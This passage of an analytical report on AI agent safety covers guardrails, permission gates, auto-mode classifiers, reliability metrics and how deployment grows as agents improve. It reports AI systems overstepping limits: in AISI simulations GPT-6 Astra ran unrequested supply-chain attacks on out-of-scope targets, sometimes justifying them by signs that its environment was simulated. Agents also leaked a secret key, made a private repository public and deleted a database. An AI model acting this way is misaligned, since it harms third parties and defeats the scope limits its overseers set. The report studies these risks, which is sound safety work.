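| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.30 / 25.93 | 82.30 / 53.50 | 78.60 / 63.79 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.13 / 25.10 | 79.84 / 53.09 | 60.91 / 48.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.43 / 16.46 | 71.60 / 41.56 | 67.90 / 44.86 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.49 / 16.05 | 65.43 / 37.04 | 64.05 / 36.36 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.56 / 15.64 | 53.09 / 31.28 | 51.24 / 30.58 |
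| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.98 / 11.93 | 44.44 / 26.75 | 42.39 / 29.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.04 / 11.93 | 28.40 / 18.93 | 21.90 / 15.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.40 / 10.70 | 22.63 / 15.64 | 18.93 / 10.70 |

Gemini 3 Pro completed up to 93.83% of the tasks, but at most 78.19% safely, and no other model reached 65% safe success. Adding safety examples and guidelines to its prompt more than doubled its safe success rate while barely changing its overall success rate. The model could evidently find working plans with or without this guidance, and the guidance led it to find safer ones. With the safety examples alone, it again completed 93.83% of the tasks, but only 58.02% safely.

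Recognizing hazards did not ensure safe plans. Qwen3 32B judged 92.6% of single actions correctly in a separate test, but even with reflection, only about 51% of its plans avoided every hazard. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it.

Among the three strongest models, reflection produced the largest reduction in high-severity hazards, the second most severe grade, which includes switching on a microwave with a sponge inside. But all nine models completed fewer tasks with reflection than with the same guidance alone, and safe success rose for only four of them.

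Whether the trade was worthwhile depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell by about four percentage points, but its safe success rate rose by ten. GPT-5 mini produced more hazard-free plans, 69.96% instead of 60.91%, but more of those plans failed at the task. Safe failures rose from about 8% of tasks to 22%, and safe successes fell. Its revisions seem to have removed hazards partly by making the plans ineffective.

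The safety standard was so strict that a plan failed even if the only remaining hazard was an open cabinet, so the figures overstate how often serious harm would occur. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, because the models received a complete description of the scene. Farag and colleagues found no significant improvement when models replanned during a task, and they suspect this was because the models already had all the relevant information. Replanning should matter more on a server, where the maintenance agent may learn only partway through that another service uses a directory.

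### Planning toward an unauthorized goal

The household agents mostly did harm by failing to deal with hazards. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI tested whether other models would carry out a planned attack that nobody had requested. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models in simulated hacking exercises. The instructions named the networks the model was allowed to attack, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and outside system, so nothing real was at risk.

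According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. These rates count only runs that reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code, not those that stopped after an earlier unauthorized step such as creating a fake identity.

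All the runs took place with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such activity, switched off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), this let the testers see what the model would attempt without intervention. The rates therefore describe the model's behavior without these filters, not the product that customers use.

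The attacks required planning over many steps. In a typical run, Astra found that the target used an open-source component, researched its maintainer, and wrote and tested malicious code. It then tried to create an account and persuade the maintainer to accept the code, sometimes after submitting harmless contributions. Many runs ended at the account stage because the model could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain a disposable email address. These failures limited the harm, and a measure that helped the model overcome obstacles would have let the attack continue.

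However, the comparison between Astra and Sol cannot isolate the effect of planning, because the models may also differ in knowledge, persistence and attitude to instructions. Astra also commented more often on signs that its environment was simulated, and it sometimes cited them as a justification for attacking. In a later AISI exercise where an attack was the assigned goal, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported. Greater ability may therefore explain part of the earlier gap, but that exercise does not isolate planning either.

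In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, by contrast, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. These results can be consistent with AISI's, because AISI designed its scenarios around one kind of attack. A model can overstep less often in routine work but more often when it is stuck on a hacking task with an apparent way out.

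A second experiment gives better evidence of what drove the behavior because it used the same model throughout. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to its instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with a complete attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Astra was presumably just as capable of planning an attack, but it usually stayed within the boundary once the instructions made it explicit. The four remaining attacks are a reason to enforce the boundary outside the model as well.

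### Predicted consequences as a guardrail

A world model can also check an action the agent has already chosen. *SafePred* (2026) predicts the risks of a computer-using agent's next action, compares them with a written safety policy, and can stop the action or have the agent revise its plan. *SeerGuard* screens the user's instruction and then assesses each action by its predicted consequences.

A system that forecasts the results of an agent's actions constrains the agent only if software outside the agent can block an action because of the forecast. The system is then a permission gate that checks the predicted result as well as the command. If the forecast is only advice, the agent can ignore it and act anyway, so the system can reduce harm only when the forecast changes the agent's decision.

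*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs using the same models. In the advisory version, the agent could consult a prediction and decide what to do with it. In the gated version, software checked every eligible action and returned it to the agent for revision if the prediction indicated a violation. The scores below are for digital office-type tasks and run from 0 to 100.

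| Model | Safety: no prediction / advice / gate | Completion: no prediction / advice / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

The gate improved the safety score of every model, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three of the four models completed less work. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction. Giving predictions as advice lowered the safety scores of two models and did not reliably help with completion. These results suggest that advisory prediction is not a dependable way to constrain agents or to raise how often they succeed.

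On simulated household tasks, the gate clearly helped only Gemini, whose rate of confirmed safe success rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. The other three models scored slightly or moderately lower with it. Small differences in this test are weak evidence of an effect, because GPT-5.6 Terra's confirmed safe success was 22.0% when optional predictions were available and 27.5% when they were not, even though it never consulted them.

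Agents may also gain little from forecasts because they don't use them well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) makes this claim about agents that could choose whether to simulate an action. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, which a prompt might also achieve with much less compute.

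The forecasts were weakest on risky actions and long-term consequences, where a guardrail needs them most. Zhao and colleagues found that a predictor could have high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky cases. If ten of the maintenance agent's 50,000 actions were destructive, a predictor that labelled every action safe would be 99.98% accurate but prevent none of the ten. Predictions also became less reliable further ahead. This is a serious limitation because *SafePred* presents long-term risk as the area where prediction has an advantage over guardrails that react only to the current action.

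Neither the maintenance agent nor a world model can predict an outage if nothing in its input shows that a second service uses the directory. The agent can check for this by planning to list the services with files open there before it deletes anything. A person approving the plan could check that it includes this step, and a gate could block the deletion until the agent has run it.

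## How use changes when agents become safer or more successful

Once its agent becomes safer or better at its job, the maintenance company has little reason to keep it at 1,000 tasks a month. The *deployment response* is the change in use that follows such an improvement, and it takes three forms. People can give the agent more tasks, which raises exposure, or tasks in which a mistake does more harm, which raises severity. They can also supervise it less, so that more harmful actions take effect and some are discovered too late to undo.

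### The break-even point

Suppose a measure divides expected harm per task by *r*, and the number of tasks then grows by a factor *g*. The new total is

expected harm afterwards = (*g* ÷ *r*) × expected harm before,

so total harm falls only while *g* is smaller than *r*. For a gate that misses 17% of destructive actions, *r* is 1 ÷ 0.17, or about 5.9. It lowers the maintenance agent's expected harm from $50 to $8.50 per task. If the company then doubles the agent's work, the total is $17,000 a month, still far below the original $50,000. At about 5,900 tasks a month, the saving is gone.

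The other two channels use up the same margin. If the average loss grows by a factor *s*, and weaker supervision raises the harmful-action rate by a factor *u*, total harm falls only while

*g* × *s* × *u* < *r*.

Doubling the number of tasks, the loss per mistake and the mistake rate multiplies expected harm by 8, to $68,000. Any one of these doublings alone would have brought it to only $17,000, so a company that reviews each change separately could approve all three and end up worse off.

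*r* depends on how well the gate catches this company's mistakes. If it missed 81% of them, as auto mode did on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested, *r* would be only 1.2, and a 25% increase in tasks would cancel the benefit. *r* also depends on what the gate replaces. With the 17% miss rate, *r* is 5.1 instead of 5.9 if the gate replaces a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

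A company has a financial reason to respond this way. If a completed task is worth $50 and 80% of tasks succeed, the average task brings in $40. Without the gate, the average task also causes $50 of expected harm, so the company loses money and should not use the agent. With the gate, expected harm falls to $8.50 per task, which leaves a net value of $31.50, and the company gains by finding more tasks for the agent. At 10,000 tasks a month, the completed work would be worth $400,000 and expected harm would be $85,000. The company might reasonably accept that, but customers whose data the agent deletes might not, since they bear part of the harm and may get none of the gain.

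### How constraints expand use

Developers often present constraints as a way to use agents more. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox for Claude Code, it promised greater autonomy as well as more security. If permission prompts were the only limit on how much agent work one person could oversee, the 84% reduction in prompts would let that person oversee 6.25 times as much. The sandbox in the maintenance example had an *r* of only 2.5, so a 6.25-fold increase in use would raise expected harm to $125,000. Anthropic has not reported how much of the extra capacity people used.

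Auto mode had a similar effect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Part of this increase is automatic, because each prompt used to count as an interruption. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). It does not describe the comparison, and early adopters may have been more productive anyway. Even so, the gap between the two figures suggests that auto mode changed supervision much more than the amount of finished work.

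In the customer stories, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Evan Magnussen, the engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, says that the research-heavy stages of its development process were not possible before auto mode. The constraint made these tasks practical, and they add new exposure to risk.

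The same engineers supervise Claude more closely when the stakes are higher. Zhou returns to manual review when Claude comments on other people's code. Magnussen doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the software company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. So people who use a mode for more tasks don't necessarily use it for riskier ones. But Anthropic chose these customers to illustrate successful use, so the stories would be unlikely to include people who had a serious accident.

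Once developers trust a constraint, they also apply it in new settings. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published tests covered Claude Code, where much of the work is in files under version control. Users of other apps may give an agent tasks that are harder to undo, such as sending messages.

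### Harm in flagged sessions

Among the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, 6.3% of those under manual approval involved serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These shares can't show which mode caused more harm in total, because Anthropic did not publish how many sessions each mode had or how often its systems flagged them. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of the sessions in each mode, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful ones with manual approval and 24 in auto mode. If they instead flagged 3% of auto mode sessions, because those sessions ran longer and contained more actions, auto mode would have 72. Auto mode would have more harmful flagged sessions than manual approval if it had more than about 2.6 times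 as many flagged sessions overall. Neither count includes harm in unflagged sessions.

Self-selection could bias the comparison in either direction, because people had to opt in to auto mode during those two months. If many were like Kunsman and kept manual approval for production systems, manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. If people chose auto mode for long, ambitious projects, more could go wrong in each auto mode session, and the comparison would understate its advantage.

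A change of default offers a better test because most users would not have selected their own mode. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic could compare all sessions on those plans shortly before and after that date, including the number of sessions, their length and the total harm, which would reflect any growth in use.

### When people switch constraints off

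People also respond to a constraint by removing it. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The share of command-line users with their own rule allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

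Suppose a quarter of the maintenance agent's tasks bypass the gate. Expected harm is then

0.75 × $8,500 + 0.25 × $50,000 = $18,875 a month,

and *r* falls from 5.9 to 2.6. Most of the remaining harm comes from tasks the gate never sees, so improving the gate would help less than persuading people to leave it on.

A stricter gate could increase expected harm. The first stage of auto mode's classifier, used alone, missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked far more harmless ones. If 25% of tasks bypassed it, expected harm would be about $15,000. If the extra refusals raised that share to 40%, expected harm would be about $22,000. The 40% is invented, but the example shows how needless stops can affect safety as well as convenience.

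Anthropic's figures on allow rules date from June, before auto mode became the default, so they mainly show how people reacted to frequent manual prompts. A less annoying constraint can get people to accept checks they would otherwise bypass. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. Auto mode benefited those engineers more than it would have benefited people who still reviewed each prompt, because their alternative was no check at all.

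### How success lengthens tasks

A more successful agent tends to receive longer tasks. The research organization METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

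Few companies would delegate work that fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to estimate how much shorter tasks must be for a higher success rate. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length *t* with probability

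0.5<sup>*t* ÷ *T*<sub>50</sub></sup>.

The 80% horizon is the length at which this equals 0.8, which is

*T*<sub>80</sub> = (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) × *T*<sub>50</sub> ≈ 0.32 × *T*<sub>50</sub>.

So an agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting just under an hour. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%.

If a new model doubles both horizons, a company that wants 80% success can assign tasks twice as long. If it assigns the same number of tasks, the agent does twice as much work at the same success rate. Suppose the maintenance agent's tasks grow from 50 actions to 100 and each action is as likely to be destructive as before. The agent then takes 20 destructive actions a month instead of ten, and expected harm rises from $50,000 to $100,000. Expected harm stays at $50,000 only if each action is half as likely to be destructive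 with the new model. A company that tracked only the number of tasks and the success rate would see no change in use.

Measured horizons follow the constant-failure model only loosely. Ord noted that METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the predicted third. Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the prediction when METR first measured it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

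In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's curve has a second parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls during a task. For AI agents, *k* was about 0.6, which reduces the ratio of the two horizons from 0.32 to 0.32<sup>1 ÷ 0.6</sup>, or about 0.15.

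| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, measured | 59 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% horizon, measured | 15 min | 27 min |
| 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 19 min | 93 min |
| 80% horizon predicted by a falling rate (*k* = 0.6) | 9 min | 44 min |

Between these models, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled. A company that judged Opus 4.5 by its 50% horizon could have assigned it tasks much longer than it could complete reliably. But single measurements are noisy, and METR has since added tasks to its set and corrected an error in its calculations.

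Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Both measured 80% horizons fall in that range. If success hardly changes across the range, the exact task length at which it crosses 80% is hard to locate, and a small improvement can move that length a long way.

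Horizons for higher success rates are even harder to estimate. The constant-rate model puts the 99% horizon at about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. With *k* at 0.6, it is closer to one-thousandth. Ord reports that the curves from Hamilton and METR fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A company that needs 99% success therefore can't use a published 50% horizon to decide which tasks are short enough for an agent.

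METR's test no longer measures newer models reliably. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

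Data from real work may be more useful for predicting what people will delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, an agent that completes 46% of tasks would complete only about 21% of tasks twice as long, so the 35% figure means success fell more slowly with length than a constant rate predicts. The kind of work probably matters too, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models.

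The same researchers used agents much more. Valued at list prices, the median researcher's daily use grew by 62% between September and October, to $2,400, while use at the 90th percentile more than doubled, to $23,000. Spending can rise because researchers run more tasks, run longer ones or use more expensive models. But if the maintenance agent's exposure grew by 62% a month, it would pass the gate's break-even point, 5.9 times its starting level, in less than four months.

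Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' real abilities lag far behind forecasts based on METR's horizons. In his analysis, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. If he is right, users who insist on dependable results will move to longer tasks more slowly than the headline horizons suggest. OpenAI's spending figures show that use can still grow very quickly.

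### Supervision as users gain experience

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets Claude take every action without asking. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

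Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but by intervening when they see a problem instead of approving each step. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this view. The most common were supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%) and Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupt to correct a technical detail are paying attention, but that doesn't show they would notice a dangerous command in time, given that the call that deleted the PocketOS database took nine seconds.

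Comparing users by experience also mixes the effects of learning and selection. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start, and more cautious users may have stopped earlier.

Actual autonomy grew mostly in the longest runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though it later declined somewhat. The rise continued smoothly through the release of new models, which suggests that people were gradually extending their trust, not simply reacting to each improvement in ability. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, use can keep expanding for months after an improvement, and a company that compares accidents in the month before and the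 month after would measure most of the improvement's benefit but little of the effect of expanded use.

Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have supervised the agent less as it improved, but a better agent also needs rescuing less often, so the fall alone doesn't show that people became less careful.

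In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which covers other kinds of agent, humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People therefore seem to supervise agents least on tasks that require many steps, where there are the most chances for error. Claude partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments.

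The stakes were still mostly low. Nearly half of the calls involved software engineering, where people can usually test the result, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls in this sample, and the number grows with use even if the share stays constant. Anthropic expects agents to move further into fields such as medicine and finance. Its figures come from a model's reading of each call, and they overstate human involvement because the model sometimes identified a person in the loop where there was none.

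### Why people watch reliable automation less

Decades before there were coding agents, psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described *automation complacency*, in which people check an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system caught far fewer of the missed malfunctions than the others did.

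People caught failures well when watching for malfunctions was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency therefore depends on having something else to do, and people usually delegate work to an agent so that they can do something else. An engineer with four agent sessions open is in a similar position to the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

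Anthropic describes something similar in Claude Code, where users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The cockpit experiments involved short sessions with frequent failures, whereas the maintenance agent takes a destructive action in only one task out of 100, so its supervisors would have much less practice at catching one. Such rare failures probably make complacency worse, though the 1993 experiment did not include any this rare.

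Suppose an administrator who watches the agent closely stops half of the destructive actions that get past the gate, which reduces the company's expected harm to $4,250 a month. If the agent's good record leads her to stop watching, the rate of harmful actions doubles and expected harm returns to $8,500 a month, solely because of the change in supervision.

### Do safety measures usually cancel themselves out?

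*Risk compensation* is the tendency of people who feel better protected to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that American drivers had responded to required safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which offset virtually all of its effect on deaths. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died. A study of Munich taxis by Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that drivers behaved less cautiously in cabs with antilock brakes, which had about as many accidents as cabs without them.

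Later evidence on other equipment is much less favorable to the idea of risk compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belt use in the United States reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that belts made people drive more carelessly. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets, of which 18 gave no support to risk compensation and only two clearly supported it.

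Drivers constantly notice antilock brakes because they change how a car handles, and can use them to go faster. A helmet or a seat belt makes no difference to the trip until there is a crash. By this reasoning, measures that make an agent more convenient should change how people use it more than measures that work unnoticed. Auto mode removes prompts that users dislike, which gives them an immediate reason to run the agent longer. Off-site backups don't change daily work, and many users may not know they exist.

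However, the road studies are a poor guide to how much the use of agents will change. A driver with better brakes can go somewhat faster, but has limited time to drive and usually shares the danger. The maintenance company could reach the break-even point of 5,900 tasks a month by running more copies of its agent.

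## Does raising task success reduce risk?

A company that spends its whole budget on making the maintenance agent better at its job could defend this as a safety measure. The argument would have four premises:

1. Much of the harm that agents do comes from mistakes.
2. Success-raising measures reduce the mistakes that do harm.
3. They do not increase the harm from agents that competently do the wrong thing.
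4. The deployment response does not cancel the gain.

The word "mistake" can cover both failures and unsafe successes, such as finishing a task with a password the agent had no right to use. This broad meaning makes the first premise easier to defend, but measures that raise the success rate target only the failures.

### How much harm comes from failed tasks

Some harm clearly comes from plain error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. In the paper's tests of simulated airline customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A correct answer or calculation would have prevented both the failure and the harm.

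Other harm comes from agents that do what someone asked. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) ran seven models through 356 tasks with real tools in a sandbox. When the user meant no harm and nobody else interfered, the models still behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks in which they reached the risky step. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a secret key into a program's code, which let the program use the key but also exposed it to anyone who could read the code. In another task, several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to. Carrying out these requests more skillfully would not have prevented the harm.

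These tasks all contained a planned risk, so the percentages don't show how much harm in everyday work comes from each source. The premise is plausible if "much" means a worthwhile amount, but raising success can't reduce harm by more than that amount. If four of the maintenance agent's ten destructive actions a month are failures at the task, halving such failures lowers expected harm from $50,000 to $40,000, and eliminating them lowers it to $30,000.

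### What the reliability study measured

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents become more dependable as they become more accurate. They divided reliability into four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
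| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How much survives when the instructions are reworded |
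| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident on tasks it completes than on those it fails |
| | Brier score | How close each confidence estimate is to the actual outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no listed constraint |
| | Harm severity | How minor the violations are when they happen |

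Equally accurate agents can differ in reliability, for example in outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36. A company could stop giving the consistent agent the tasks it always fails, which would also prevent any damage it does on them. It couldn't do this with the other agent, which might fail any task.

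The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. A language model judged the violations.

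### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in reliability

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

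Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Most models already handled tool failures and changed formats well. Many still had trouble with reworded instructions, though the latest models generally did a little better.

The two ranges are not directly comparable. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, because failing every time counts as consistent. A measure on which a weak agent already scores 0.69 has less room to rise than accuracy does. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, also concedes that reliability's progress is not necessarily slow just because it is slower than accuracy's. If the trend at the time continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable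 in three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

The final version also corrects two problems. The earlier formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs ended the same way, and some agents could find GAIA's answers in a local file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The general pattern remained after the researchers fixed the formula and blocked access to the answers.

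### What the separate safety score implies

Rabanser and colleagues count safety as part of reliability but leave it out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% could still have a high average. They treat any decline in safety as a failure that gains elsewhere can't offset.

This narrows the dispute considerably. Even researchers who place safety within reliability would not accept a higher overall score as proof of lower risk. A company would have to look at the safety score itself, which is

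safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity).

The part in parentheses has the same form as expected harm per task, which is the harmful-action rate multiplied by severity. The score leaves out exposure, so it can't show how much total harm results from heavier use.

The severity scale also understates how much real losses differ. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, so a catastrophe counts only four times as much as a minor lapse. At the maintenance company, a deleted directory costs $5,000, while putting a report in the wrong folder might cost $5. An agent that made one such deletion instead of five filing errors could improve its safety score and still cost the company more.

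### Safetywashing

Even if accurate agents also get better safety scores, raising accuracy may not make agents safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned against reading safety benchmarks that way in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

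Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82.2% with model capability, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% among the capability tests themselves. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

Larger models generally do better on benchmarks like ETHICS, so a larger model's better score is weak evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything. It also doesn't show that the model is safer in ways that don't improve with size. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety research to concentrate on properties that general progress won't produce by itself.

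General progress can still prevent harm. If a better model stops deleting the wrong directories, the maintenance company saves money whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They say that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though such systems could do more damage in malicious hands. Their argument is about who deserves credit for an improvement and where researchers should put their effort, and it leaves open whether the improvement reduces harm.

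Princeton's published scores allow a rough version of the same test on agents. Ranking the 15 agents by accuracy and by each of five other scores gives these correlations:

| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.90 |
| Compliance | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 |
| Discrimination | 0.42 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 |

The first row fits Ren and colleagues' finding that the Brier score and accuracy had a 95.5% correlation across the chat models they tested. The reliability study measures predictability only by the Brier score, so part of the modest rise in overall reliability may reflect higher accuracy. Discrimination is more independent of accuracy. The most accurate of the 15 agents tied for last place on it, scoring 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

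The compliance results best support the premise that raising task success reduces harmful mistakes, because the more accurate agents broke constraints less often. But this is partly because a wrong answer can itself count as a violation. One constraint on GAIA is not to state false information as fact, and one on τ-bench is to charge and refund the correct amounts.

The severity of violations tracked accuracy much less closely. With only 15 agents, a correlation of 0.39 could easily be due to chance, and agents with few violations provide little data on severity. Some agents also depart from the trend. One completed 79.0% of tasks and broke a constraint in about 6%, while another completed 46.7% and broke one in about 3%, with similar severity. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide to how often an agent will make listed mistakes, but a poor guide to how severe they will be.

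### Training one model to be more helpful

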